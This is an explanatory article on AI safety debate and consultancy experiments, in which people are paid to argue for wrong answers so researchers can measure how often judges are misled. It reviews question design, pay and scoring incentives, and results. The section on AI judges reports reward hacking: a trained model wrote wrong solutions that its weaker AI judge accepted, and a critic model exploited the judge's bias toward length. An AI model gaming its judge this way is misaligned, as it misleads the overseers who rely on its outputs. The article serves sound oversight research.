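# What we learn from humans paid to argue for false answers

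## Why researchers pay people to defend wrong answers

Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have run experiments in which one person argues for an answer the researchers know is wrong. A second person, who cannot look up the facts, hears the argument and picks an answer, and the researchers count how often that person picks the wrong one. They want to know how well people can supervise an AI system that has more knowledge than they do and may not report it truthfully.

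*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of one such session. The debater had read "The Cool War", a science fiction story about a Russian spy called Pashkov, and the judge had not. The judge had to decide why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, but the debater had to argue that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. As evidence, the debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". For about ten rounds the judge asked for more: a plot summary, the opening and ending of the story, and any evidence for the other answer. The debater supplied much of this, including the moment when Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice and, much later, the Cubans' arrest. But the debater never mentioned that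 Pashkov leaves the invoice in a stolen car and that the Cubans are blamed as a result. The judge suspected that the debater was hiding something, but still gave the wrong answer a 60% probability.

Another judge got the same question with two debaters, one for each answer. This judge also moved towards the wrong answer at first, reaching 70% confidence in it. Then the debater for the right answer quoted the passage about the invoice and the stolen car, and the judge ended 99% sure of the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for the contrast, so they show how a false argument can win or lose, but not how often each happens.

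The *judge* is the person or model who must pick the right answer after reading or questioning the advocates. An *advocate* is a person or model assigned to argue for one answer, whatever they believe, and the *false side* is the advocate whose answer the study's key marks as wrong. In a *debate*, two advocates defend opposing answers before one judge. In a *consultancy*, the judge hears only one advocate, and the researchers assign that advocate the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is closer to everyday chatbot use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. The *information gap* is what the advocates can see or understand and the judge cannot. In "The Cool War" it was the whole story except the passages the debaters quoted.

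The advocate in these studies stands in for an AI system. Developers train language models partly on human approval. People rate the outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that get high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training will reward answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Studying this problem directly requires a system more capable than its supervisor, and few existed in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposed giving the advocates information that the judge lacks, so that an advocate who "knows more" replaces one who "thinks better".

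A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people as the debaters, because the models of the time could not debate in ordinary language. Models can now do so, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides before human judges. Using debaters who know more than the judge to stand in for debaters who are more intelligent remains a compromise, though. An honest debater can close a gap in knowledge by showing the judge a quotation, but it is less clear what closes a gap in reasoning.

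### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed a scheme in which two AI agents receive the same question and each state an answer. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing the game repeatedly. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and an agent that has learned to win will be honest. Irving and colleagues thought the claim needed to be tested in each setting.

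Their example with prime numbers shows why it might hold. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it and give new figures, and Bob again points to the wrong part, until they disagree about a single number. The judge couldn't have counted all the primes, but only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime.

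The general version comes from complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can check a statement q in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Alone, the judge can settle only questions where H(q) gives the answer. In a debate of two moves, Alice wins if she has an opening x that survives every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further move adds another "there exists" or "for all". With polynomially many moves and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

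The argument assumes that Bob can find the false half and that the judge will recognise the lie once Bob has exposed it. Experiments can probe both assumptions. On the first, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observed that the original theory let the honest side compute for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. The evidence on the second is less encouraging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories and added rhetorical tricks, such as jargon or padding, to one side. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), pooled over debates in which it was right and debates in which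 it was wrong. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI model, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

The scheme itself doesn't require anyone to lie. Both agents choose what to argue, and they may agree. In their tests, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, a system trained to play well would end up honest. They thought assigning roles was especially useful with human players, who might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth.

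"AI Safety via Debate" describes a test in which two programs, one honest and one lying, argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed. Both debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during play. Most studies with people also fix the wrong answer beforehand, which probably makes the liar's job harder too.

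Current plans still rely on the claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, describes how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work. One of its four main premises is that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest.

### Assigned, knowing, rewarded

"Paying people to lie" covers three conditions: researchers assign the advocate an answer to defend, the advocate knows it is false, and the advocate gains if the judge believes it. Studies differ in which of these conditions they include, and this affects how their results should be interpreted.

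Assigning people an answer to defend guarantees that someone argues the false side of every question. Without assignment, researchers get something like what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls "open consultancy", where the advocate picks the answer. An advocate who picks the wrong one has usually made an honest mistake, so the judge's error then measures trust in a sincere expert. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. An advocate free to choose might be right far more than half the time, so comparing a rival method with assigned consultancy makes the rival look better.

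Researchers can't easily guarantee that a debater arguing for a false answer knows it is false. Michael and colleagues' debaters had read the stories, but afterwards they rated the officially correct answer as evenly disputable in about 10% of cases, and as more or less wrong in another 3%. In those cases, the debater assigned the "wrong" answer may have believed it, and may even have been right. Carro and colleagues did not give their debating model the correct answers, relying instead on its being stronger than the judges on standard benchmarks, so we don't know whether it "knew" that a given claim was false.

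Human debaters can also be rewarded for persuading the judge. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer, and ranked the debaters on leaderboards. A debater arguing for a false answer therefore gained by raising its probability from 20% to 40%, even if the judge still favored the other answer. In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, models argued because a prompt told them to and weren't rewarded for succeeding. A low success rate under those conditions is weak evidence about what a motivated advocate could do. Motivated advocates are the concern because training rewards a model for whatever persuades its judge.

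### Success rate, baseline and added error

The *success rate* is the share of cases in which the judge's final choice is the false side's answer. This rate alone doesn't show whether the false side misled anyone, because judges might have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The *baseline* is how often judges choose the wrong answer without the advocates' arguments, and the *added error* is their error rate with the arguments minus the baseline.

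Take two invented studies with 100 judges each, in which every judge hears only the false side.

| | Judges who would otherwise guess | Judges who already know something |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the argument (baseline) | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong after the argument (success rate) | 40 | 40 |
| Added error | −10 points | +20 points |

The false side succeeded 40% of the time in both studies. In the left-hand study, the judges did better than chance, perhaps because the advocate had to quote real passages or dodged a question too obviously. In the right-hand study, the argument doubled the judges' errors, misleading at least 20 of the 80 who would otherwise have been right.

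In the best-known result, Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. That is a real success for the liars, because judges could ask questions for as long as they liked. But the judges had started out almost exactly undecided, so the result does not show that listening to a liar was worse than tossing a coin.

Measuring a baseline can change how a result is interpreted. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were wrong 58.7% of the time before debate and 42.4% of the time afterward. The final rate would look bad without the baseline, which shows that errors fell by about 16 percentage points. The researchers had picked obscure scientific topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. With consultancy, the error rate went from 48.75% to 51.25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.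 *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Errors fell from 36.8% to 29.9% after debate and rose from 38.6% to 40.0% after consultancy.

Those consultancy figures pool honest and dishonest advocates, which can hide the effect of each. If dishonest advocates add 20 points of error and honest ones remove 20, the effects can average out to zero, and arguments appear to do nothing. Measuring the false side's effect requires separating out the sessions in which the advocate was wrong. Debates don't have this problem because every session has a false side.

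Carro and colleagues got their baseline by asking the same judges the question before and after they saw the arguments. The alternative is to have a separate group of judges answer without seeing any arguments. Asking the same judges twice needs fewer people, but a judge who has already committed to an answer may be slower to change it. Liu and colleagues compared debates with tricks to debates without them, which isolates the effect of the tricks but doesn't measure how the arguments as a whole affected the judges.

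### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a model whose judgments often provide the reward for training another model. The model being trained can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and no access to the correct answers during training. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers found that adding a critic, which they rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its objections kept getting longer, and it won on almost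 every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length.

The makers of AI judges want examples of skilled false argument so that they can find out which false arguments fool a judge before a model in training does, and train the judge on those failures. Michael and colleagues, who released their transcripts for training models, warn that if dishonest debaters are artificially weak, strong dishonest strategies might appear only in much more capable systems, when the honest side has had no practice answering them. Irving and Askell had raised the same problem with people, noting that debaters picked at random may lose when they lie because they are bad at lying, and that experts in a subject may have experience only in telling the truth about it.

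## Choosing the questions, the people and the pay

The quality of a false argument depends partly on choices researchers make before anyone starts arguing: which question to ask, how much the judge can see, whom to hire and what to reward. These choices also affect the success rate directly. A study with arguable questions will record deceptions that never happened, and a study that lets judges skim the source text may record few deceptions even if its advocates lie well.

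### What a question needs

Researchers count a judge as misled whenever the judge's answer differs from the answer key, so they need to be sure the key is correct. They also need a *distractor* (the wrong answer the false side defends) that an intelligent person can make a case for. And the judge must be unable to work out or look up the answer alone. Meeting all three requirements is hard because the questions with the most tempting distractors tend to have the most doubtful keys.

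The question about "The Cool War" came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them old science fiction stories. To make it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021, *QuALITY*) hired 22 writers, most with a degree or work experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions with four options each. Five people then read each question and its options, got the text for 40 seconds (enough to skim it or search for a word), and had five more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text and answered with no time limit. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on one answer and most of the untimed readers called the question answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620. The questions that most of the timed readers got wrong, about half of the total, became the hard subset.

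The writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that careful readers agreed on and hurried readers got wrong. The bonus gave them a reason to write wrong options that would fool someone who hadn't read the story, and such options are easier for an advocate to defend later.

To check how reliable the answer key was, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, with no time limit. The majority answer matched the key for 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Debate researchers want hard questions, and on roughly one in nine of these, most people who had read the whole story disagreed with the key.

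Michael and colleagues filtered further, using only hard questions on which every untimed reader had agreed with the answer key. They also dropped questions that readers thought needed only a sentence or two of context, because an honest debater could settle those with one quotation. Even after this, they estimated from the debaters' ratings that a perfect judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time, so the side arguing against the key could win 7% of debates without deceiving anyone.

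### Picking the distractor

A QuALITY question has three wrong options, and researchers have to choose one. Pang and colleagues asked the untimed readers which of the options they had rejected was the best distractor. The readers didn't agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.71 for the answer.

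In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues accepted a wrong option if at least three of the five hurried readers picked it, or if more than half of the untimed readers named it the best distractor. They discarded questions where no wrong option met either condition. Michael and colleagues used only the untimed readers' judgments and took the option those readers named most often.

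In the single-turn study, judges did worse when the distractor had qualified only through the untimed readers than when it had qualified only through the hurried ones. Judges who saw written arguments were right 67.7% of the time in the first case and 71.2% in the second. The gap was wider without arguments (62.5% against 70.2%), so better false arguments don't explain it. One might have expected the opposite result, because the hurried readers' mistakes show what actually fools people who haven't read the story, while the untimed readers were only guessing what would fool others. Parrish and colleagues had no convincing explanation. In practice, the choice between the two kinds of distractor seems to matter less than measuring the baseline separately for each.

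The options can also give the answer away. When Pang and colleagues showed language models the questions and options without the stories, the best model picked the right option 43.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Human judges don't seem to notice these clues. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates and consultancies, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. But an AI judge might use the clues, and the stories may also have been in its training data, since they are in the public domain. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. Anyone who uses these questions with an AI judge needs to check first how often it picks the right answer without seeing any arguments.

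### Physics puzzles and film reviews

With a story, the advocate has read something that the judge hasn't. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report on experiments with a different kind of gap, in which the judge has all the facts but struggles to reason from them. Their team at OpenAI took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and that is the weight of water it turns into.)

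The team had also tried questions about texts, but settled on physics partly because the puzzles force a judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts. This is closer to the problem of supervising an AI system that reasons better than its supervisor. It was also more work, because the researchers had to understand each puzzle thoroughly themselves. They ended up with only a few they were really happy with, whereas QuALITY has thousands of questions.

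Ought (2020), a research organisation, found an easier source of false claims. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false, and then collected quotations to support it whether or not it was true. Reviews are short, and nobody has to write four answer options. The judges also could not tell true claims from false ones without the evidence. They guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, and their median estimate was 50% for both.

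The answer key is weak because it relies on one person's confidence. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, knowing the experiment's purpose, and looked for ones that would suit its argument format. Ought later reviewed nine claims that were labelled false but that the judges' combined verdict had accepted, and concluded that three were not necessarily false. The judges may not have been deceived in those three cases, and a second reader for each claim might have caught the problem in advance.

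### How questions fail

Some questions have a best answer but no false one. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reread a sample of their own material and found two broad classes of question. Questions of fact had one clearly right answer and one false one. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be defended and one was merely better or more complete. A judge who picks the second-best description of a mood is wrong according to the key but hasn't been persuaded of anything false.

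Michael and colleagues dealt with this by telling judges to look for the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and by explaining to everyone how the questions were created. This gives the judge a definite target even when the question is poor, but a debate can then turn into an argument about what the question writer had in mind. The researchers still blamed a bad question in 13% of the debates that judges got wrong.

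Other questions leave out something that the answer depends on. The OpenAI team discovered that several of its puzzles had this flaw only when they tried to argue for the false answer and found the argument reasonable. This suggests an easy check for any study, which is to have someone write the best possible argument for the distractor and show it to a person who knows the subject before using the question. Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers was better. Their example is "The King of France is bald", which is awkward to call true or false because France has no king.

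A question can also have an answer that is certain but that nobody can explain. The OpenAI team tried one about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the coiled spring toy. Videos showed what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could convincingly explain why. An honest debater could only have said that it happens, while a dishonest one could have offered a neat explanation of why it doesn't. The team decided to avoid such questions, since they didn't expect debate to work on them.

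Finally, the refutation may not fit the format. One of Ought's false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In his review, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, for instance because one of the characters had finished college, but the clues were scattered and the opponent could reply only with short quotations. The judges erred here more because of the length limit than because of the advocate's skill.

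### How much the judge can see

The studies that used QuALITY stories created the information gap in different ways. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the whole story, the arguments and the quoted passages. Judges could click on a quotation to see it in context. In the two-turn study, they allowed five minutes per judgment. They based this limit on a pilot, in which three-quarters of the better judges' responses took at most 101 seconds with the first arguments and at most 195 seconds with the story, just under five minutes in total.

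Timed access puts judges in the position of a busy supervisor who can spot-check a claim but not read everything, and it makes quoting out of context riskier. But judges can do quite well without the advocates. In the single-turn study, judges who had only the story and 90 seconds were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges in this position learn more from skimming than from the arguments, and so give the arguments little attention. Changing the limit doesn't seem to help much, since Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds in their pilots and found almost no difference in accuracy.

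Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. The software highlighted real quotations so that nobody could invent one. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. Hiding the text keeps the baseline near 50% and forces the judge to depend on the advocates, as a person would when supervising a system that knows far more. It also gives the false side its greatest advantage, since a judge who can't open the story can't discover what the advocate left out.

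Hiding the text from judges means the study needs many people. A judge who has seen one debate about a story knows too much to judge another, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Two or three people would read a story and debate its questions, and the others would judge. The study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

### Whom to hire

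For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a freelancing site. They received 112 applications and invited 26 people to a trial, which 24 completed for $36 each. The applicants worked through example arguments, then read a new story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two of the researchers rated how convincing each argument was, how useful its quotations were, and how closely a judge would have to read it. The team hired the top 14 applicants.

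The trial for the two-turn study was similar. Fourteen freelancers each wrote 15 counter-arguments, and two graders scored them from 1 to 5 on how convincing they were, how much their quotations helped and how directly they answered the original argument. To get the top score for being convincing, a counter-argument had to be able to persuade even someone who could see the story. Parrish and colleagues hired 10 or 12 people (the paper gives both figures).

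These trials screen out people who write badly or haven't read the story. But neither had a separate score for defending false answers, and someone who argues well for the right answer may be mediocre at arguing for a wrong one. A researcher who mainly wants strong false arguments could have applicants defend only distractors in the trial and let real judges decide who is convincing.

Michael and colleagues looked for people used to arguing for assigned positions. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Another was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The remaining six were members of the research team, who knew what the study was meant to test. Everyone took turns as debater and judge, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. As a result, the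 judges knew the dishonest debaters' methods far better than a stranger would, and the debaters knew what these judges wanted to hear.

The physics puzzles needed advocates who understood the physics, so the OpenAI team used its own researchers, a few colleagues and hired contractors. An expert can invent a false argument that sounds like real physics. But with so few people, it's difficult to tell whether a result reflects the format or the unusual ability of those who took part.

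Judges also need screening, because a careless judge's mistakes look just like a deceived judge's. The single-turn study recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of 400 people who took a reading test, 249 scored above the 90% threshold and 194 went on to judge. About one task in ten was a check in which the wrong answer came with an argument or quotation from an unrelated question, so anyone paying attention should have rejected it. Parrish and colleagues removed the 6.2% of workers who scored below 60% on these checks. The OpenAI team had also started with Mechanical Turk workers, but stopped using them because they rushed.

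For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who did best in the pilot. Selecting judges this way reduces noise, but it probably also lowers the false side's success rate, and the result then applies only to good judges.

### What to pay for

In the single-turn study, writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus for each judge who chose their answer. The bonus was $0.10 if they had argued for the true answer and $0.50 if they had argued for the false one. Parrish and colleagues set the higher rate because false answers are harder to defend. Judges were right about 72% of the time, so a writer could expect a bonus of about 0.72 × $0.10 = $0.072 per judge for defending the true answer and 0.28 × $0.50 = $0.14 for defending the false one. With a flat bonus of $0.10, the expected bonus for the false answer would have been only $0.028, less than half that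 for the true one.

These figures fit what the writers received, which averaged $7.43 per story. They wrote about 14.2 arguments per story, split roughly equally between true and false answers, and five judges read each argument. At an average of $0.106 per judge, that comes to about $7.53 per story.

The two-turn study raised both rates. It also paid the false side's bonus when the judge abstained.

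| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per judge, true side | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Bonus per judge, false side | $0.50 | $0.75, also if the judge abstains |
| Expected bonus at 72% correct, true side | $0.072 | $0.144 |
| Expected bonus at 72% correct, false side | $0.14 | $0.21 |
| Judge accuracy at which both sides earn the same | 83% | 79% |

In the single-turn study, the false side earned five times as much as the true side for winning over one more judge. A writer who had worked out which answers were false would therefore earn the most by spending the most time on those and rushing the rest. Judges might then do badly because the true arguments were rushed, which isn't the effect that anyone wanted to measure. Paying for abstentions is also a problem, because a writer can earn the full $0.75 by leaving the judge confused.

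Michael and colleagues paid people by the hour and used scores and leaderboards to motivate them. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rule rewards honest reporting. A judge who believes an answer with probability q but reports p expects to score q·log₂(p) + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − p) before the time penalty, and this is largest when p = q. The time penalty gives the judge a reason to stop once another round is unlikely to help.

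The debaters' score was also a base-2 logarithm but carried no such penalty, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly on purpose to end the debate sooner. Judges, debaters with the correct answer and debaters with the incorrect one had separate leaderboards, so nobody fell behind just because they were assigned the harder side more often.

For the false side, though, logarithmic scoring discourages risky lies. A lie might have an even chance of moving the judge to 95% confidence in the false answer or, if exposed, to 5%. A debater who tells it scores about −2.2 on average, while one who only confuses the judge, leaving them at 40%, scores −1.3. The cautious debater ranks higher on the leaderboard but never persuades the judge of the false answer, whereas the lie succeeds half the time. A flat bonus for each judge won would favour the lie. A study that uses logarithmic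 scoring may therefore understate how often people motivated purely to win could deceive a judge, although it's unclear how closely the debaters followed the arithmetic.

The judges' pay matters for the same reason. In the two-turn study, a judge who moved the slider all the way to one answer initially gained $0.60 if it was right and lost $0.60 if it was wrong, while abstaining earned $0.15. With these and the intermediate payments, abstaining paid better when a judge was less than about 60% confident. The judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and several said in a survey that they didn't like to seem indecisive. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better below 75% confidence, and assured the judges that they wouldn't lose the job for abstaining often.

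### What the advocates knew

Parrish and colleagues did not tell the writers in their single-turn study which answers were wrong. They gave each writer a story, a question and an answer to defend, and revealed the correct answer only later, with feedback on how the judges had voted. We therefore have to infer that the writers of false arguments knew they were false. This is reasonable in most cases, because individual untimed readers of the QuALITY stories agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time when choosing among four options, and the writers had only two. But some of the "false" arguments were probably sincere. This matters to anyone using them as examples of deception, because the label records only whether the answer was wrong.

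Parrish and colleagues don't say whether the writers in their two-turn study knew which answer was correct. The writers saw the full story and both answers, with an argument for each, so they were at least as well placed to work it out.

Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer only after the debate. Until then, the debaters had to rely on their reading of the story, though the researchers thought debaters could often guess the intended answer even when they disagreed with it. In the physics experiments, the debater on the false side knew the answer was false. Barnes and Christiano describe arguments whose conclusion both debaters knew to be flawed. Ought's method best ensures that people knew their false claims were false, because it counted a claim as false only if its author was at least 90% sure that it was.

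Researchers can find out which answer advocates believe, and how strongly, by asking them before they start writing. Michael and colleagues had their debaters rate the official answer only after the debate, when the answer key was on the screen. By then, seeing the key or arguing for one side could have influenced their ratings.

Advocates and judges should also know what they are taking part in. Pang and colleagues said in their job advertisement that they would release the questions publicly for AI research without identifying the writers, and later named only those who agreed to it. Judges also have an interest in learning when someone has misled them. In the single-turn study, they found out immediately after each answer. This was fair to them and helped them improve, but it also changed how they behaved. Of 91 judges who answered a later survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments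 from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. In the pilot for the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues withheld the results until a few days after the judges had finished, which avoids this problem but leaves people believing false answers for longer.

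## Written arguments read by strangers

The cheapest way to collect false arguments is to have people write them in advance for judges to read later. Several judges can read the same text, which helps researchers tell whether an argument is persuasive or a judge is gullible. But the judge can't ask the writer anything, and the writer can't respond to the judge's doubts. Parrish and colleagues ran two studies of this kind, in which the arguments made little difference to how often judges were wrong. Ought ran another, and the result depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' answers.

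### Quotations helped, arguments didn't

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues collected 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, half of them for wrong answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. One question asked what showed that Si Pond, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer, according to the key, was that he didn't expect to be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The writer assigned the wrong answer had to argue that it was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer claimed that people in Si's profession valued symbols of prestige while he only wanted enough money to live on, and quoted a line from the story saying he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible". The quotations were real, and a judge could reasonably have taken them as signs of humility.

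The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge answered the same question in more than one condition. The second condition separates the effect of the quotations the writers chose from the effect of their arguments. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, split by how the distractor had qualified.

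| How the distractor qualified | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers picked it | 29.8 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| Untimed readers named it the best distractor | 37.5 | 27.7 | 32.3 |
| Both (about half of the questions) | 32.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |

In every row, judges made the fewest errors with quotations and no arguments, so the added error depends on the baseline. Adding both quotations and arguments to the story lowered the error rate by 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points, but adding arguments to the story and quotations raised it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. I would include the quotations when measuring the effect of an advocate's whole case, because the false side chose those too.

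For someone deciding what to show a busy supervisor, though, the comparison with quotations alone matters more, and it favours leaving the arguments out.

Quotations helped judges even though the side arguing for the false answer had picked half of them. Judges could click on a quotation to see it in context, so even a misleading one probably led them to a part of the story relevant to the question.

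The judges seem to have spent little time on the arguments. The median judge answered after 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 seconds with quotations, and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take roughly 40 seconds to read, so judges either skimmed them or spent less time on the story. Of the 91 judges surveyed, 21 (23%) had ignored the arguments, 51 said they had used them, and 19 gave no clear answer. Those who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, but those who said they read the quotations did significantly better.

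For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges choosing its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with the share who chose it from the story alone. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points, or 2.8 when judges saw the quotations without the arguments. True and false arguments were about equally long, so length favoured neither side. But a writer arguing for a false answer might gain about eight points by using three quotations to the opponent's one, if the quotations themselves persuaded judges. Writers may instead have quoted more when they had a better case. Parrish and colleagues also looked for words that successful arguments had in common and found no pattern.

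### Adding a rebuttal and the option to abstain

In the single-turn study, neither writer saw the other's argument, so nobody pointed out what the false side had omitted. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues gave new writers the existing arguments and asked them to rebut one. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they answered other questions with the story and quotations but no arguments. They could also abstain, and the incentive to abstain was weak at first and strong later.

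| | First judgment, weak incentive | First judgment, strong incentive | Second judgment, weak incentive | Second judgment, strong incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Story and quotations** | | | | |
| Correct (%) | 74.8 | 63.3 | 74.8 | 66.7 |
| Wrong (%) | 17.1 | 13.7 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Abstained (%) | 8.0 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| Correct answers per wrong one | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| **Story, quotations and arguments** | | | | |
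| Correct (%) | 72.8 | 60.6 | 72.2 | 64.7 |
| Wrong (%) | 20.4 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 13.3 |
| Abstained (%) | 6.8 | 26.1 | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| Correct answers per wrong one | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Under weak incentives, wrong answers rose from 17.1% without the arguments to 20.4% with them, and judges were more often confident in a wrong answer. Under strong incentives, wrong answers went from 13.7% to 13.3%. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments in either case. This is weak evidence that the arguments were harmless, because the study had only 16 judges, and the statistics for the confidence ratings imply that only 13 were included in that analysis. With so few judges, the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points.

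Abstentions complicate the comparison between incentives. Among judges who chose an answer, the first-round error rate under weak incentives was 18.6% without arguments and 21.9% with them. Under strong incentives, it was 17.8% without arguments and 18.0% with them. So judges who saw arguments and chose an answer were more accurate under strong incentives, perhaps because those swayed by a false argument were often unsure and now abstained. But the strong incentives came later in the study, when the judges also had more practice.

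The rebuttals changed very little. With arguments and weak incentives, 20.4% of answers were wrong before the rebuttals and 20.7% after. With strong incentives, correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but they rose almost as much (from 63.3% to 66.7%) for judges who saw only the extra quotations.

Poor writing doesn't explain this. Team members read four of the stories and rated every argument about them from 1 to 10, with two raters per argument. Initial arguments averaged 7.5 for the true side and 7.2 for the false side, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. A high score meant that the rater couldn't think of a much better argument for the same answer, so the scores measure how well the writers argued for their answer, not how persuasive the two sides were. The two raters' scores for the same argument typically differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points, more than the gap between the sides. The researchers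 had asked for rebuttals that responded to the opposing argument, and 90% of the true side's and 85% of the false side's clearly did.

### Judging one step at a time

Ought tried to make false arguments easier to catch by breaking them into steps. An expert wrote each claim about a film review, supported it with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with quotations. Ought calls this structure a claim tree. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step, whether the claim was true or false. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, a judge might see only the subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim would be if they were all true.

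Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed, so the judges needed to find only one bad step to reject a false claim. At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose which percentile of their judgments to use and what threshold it had to meet. For instance, if four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails a threshold of 50%.

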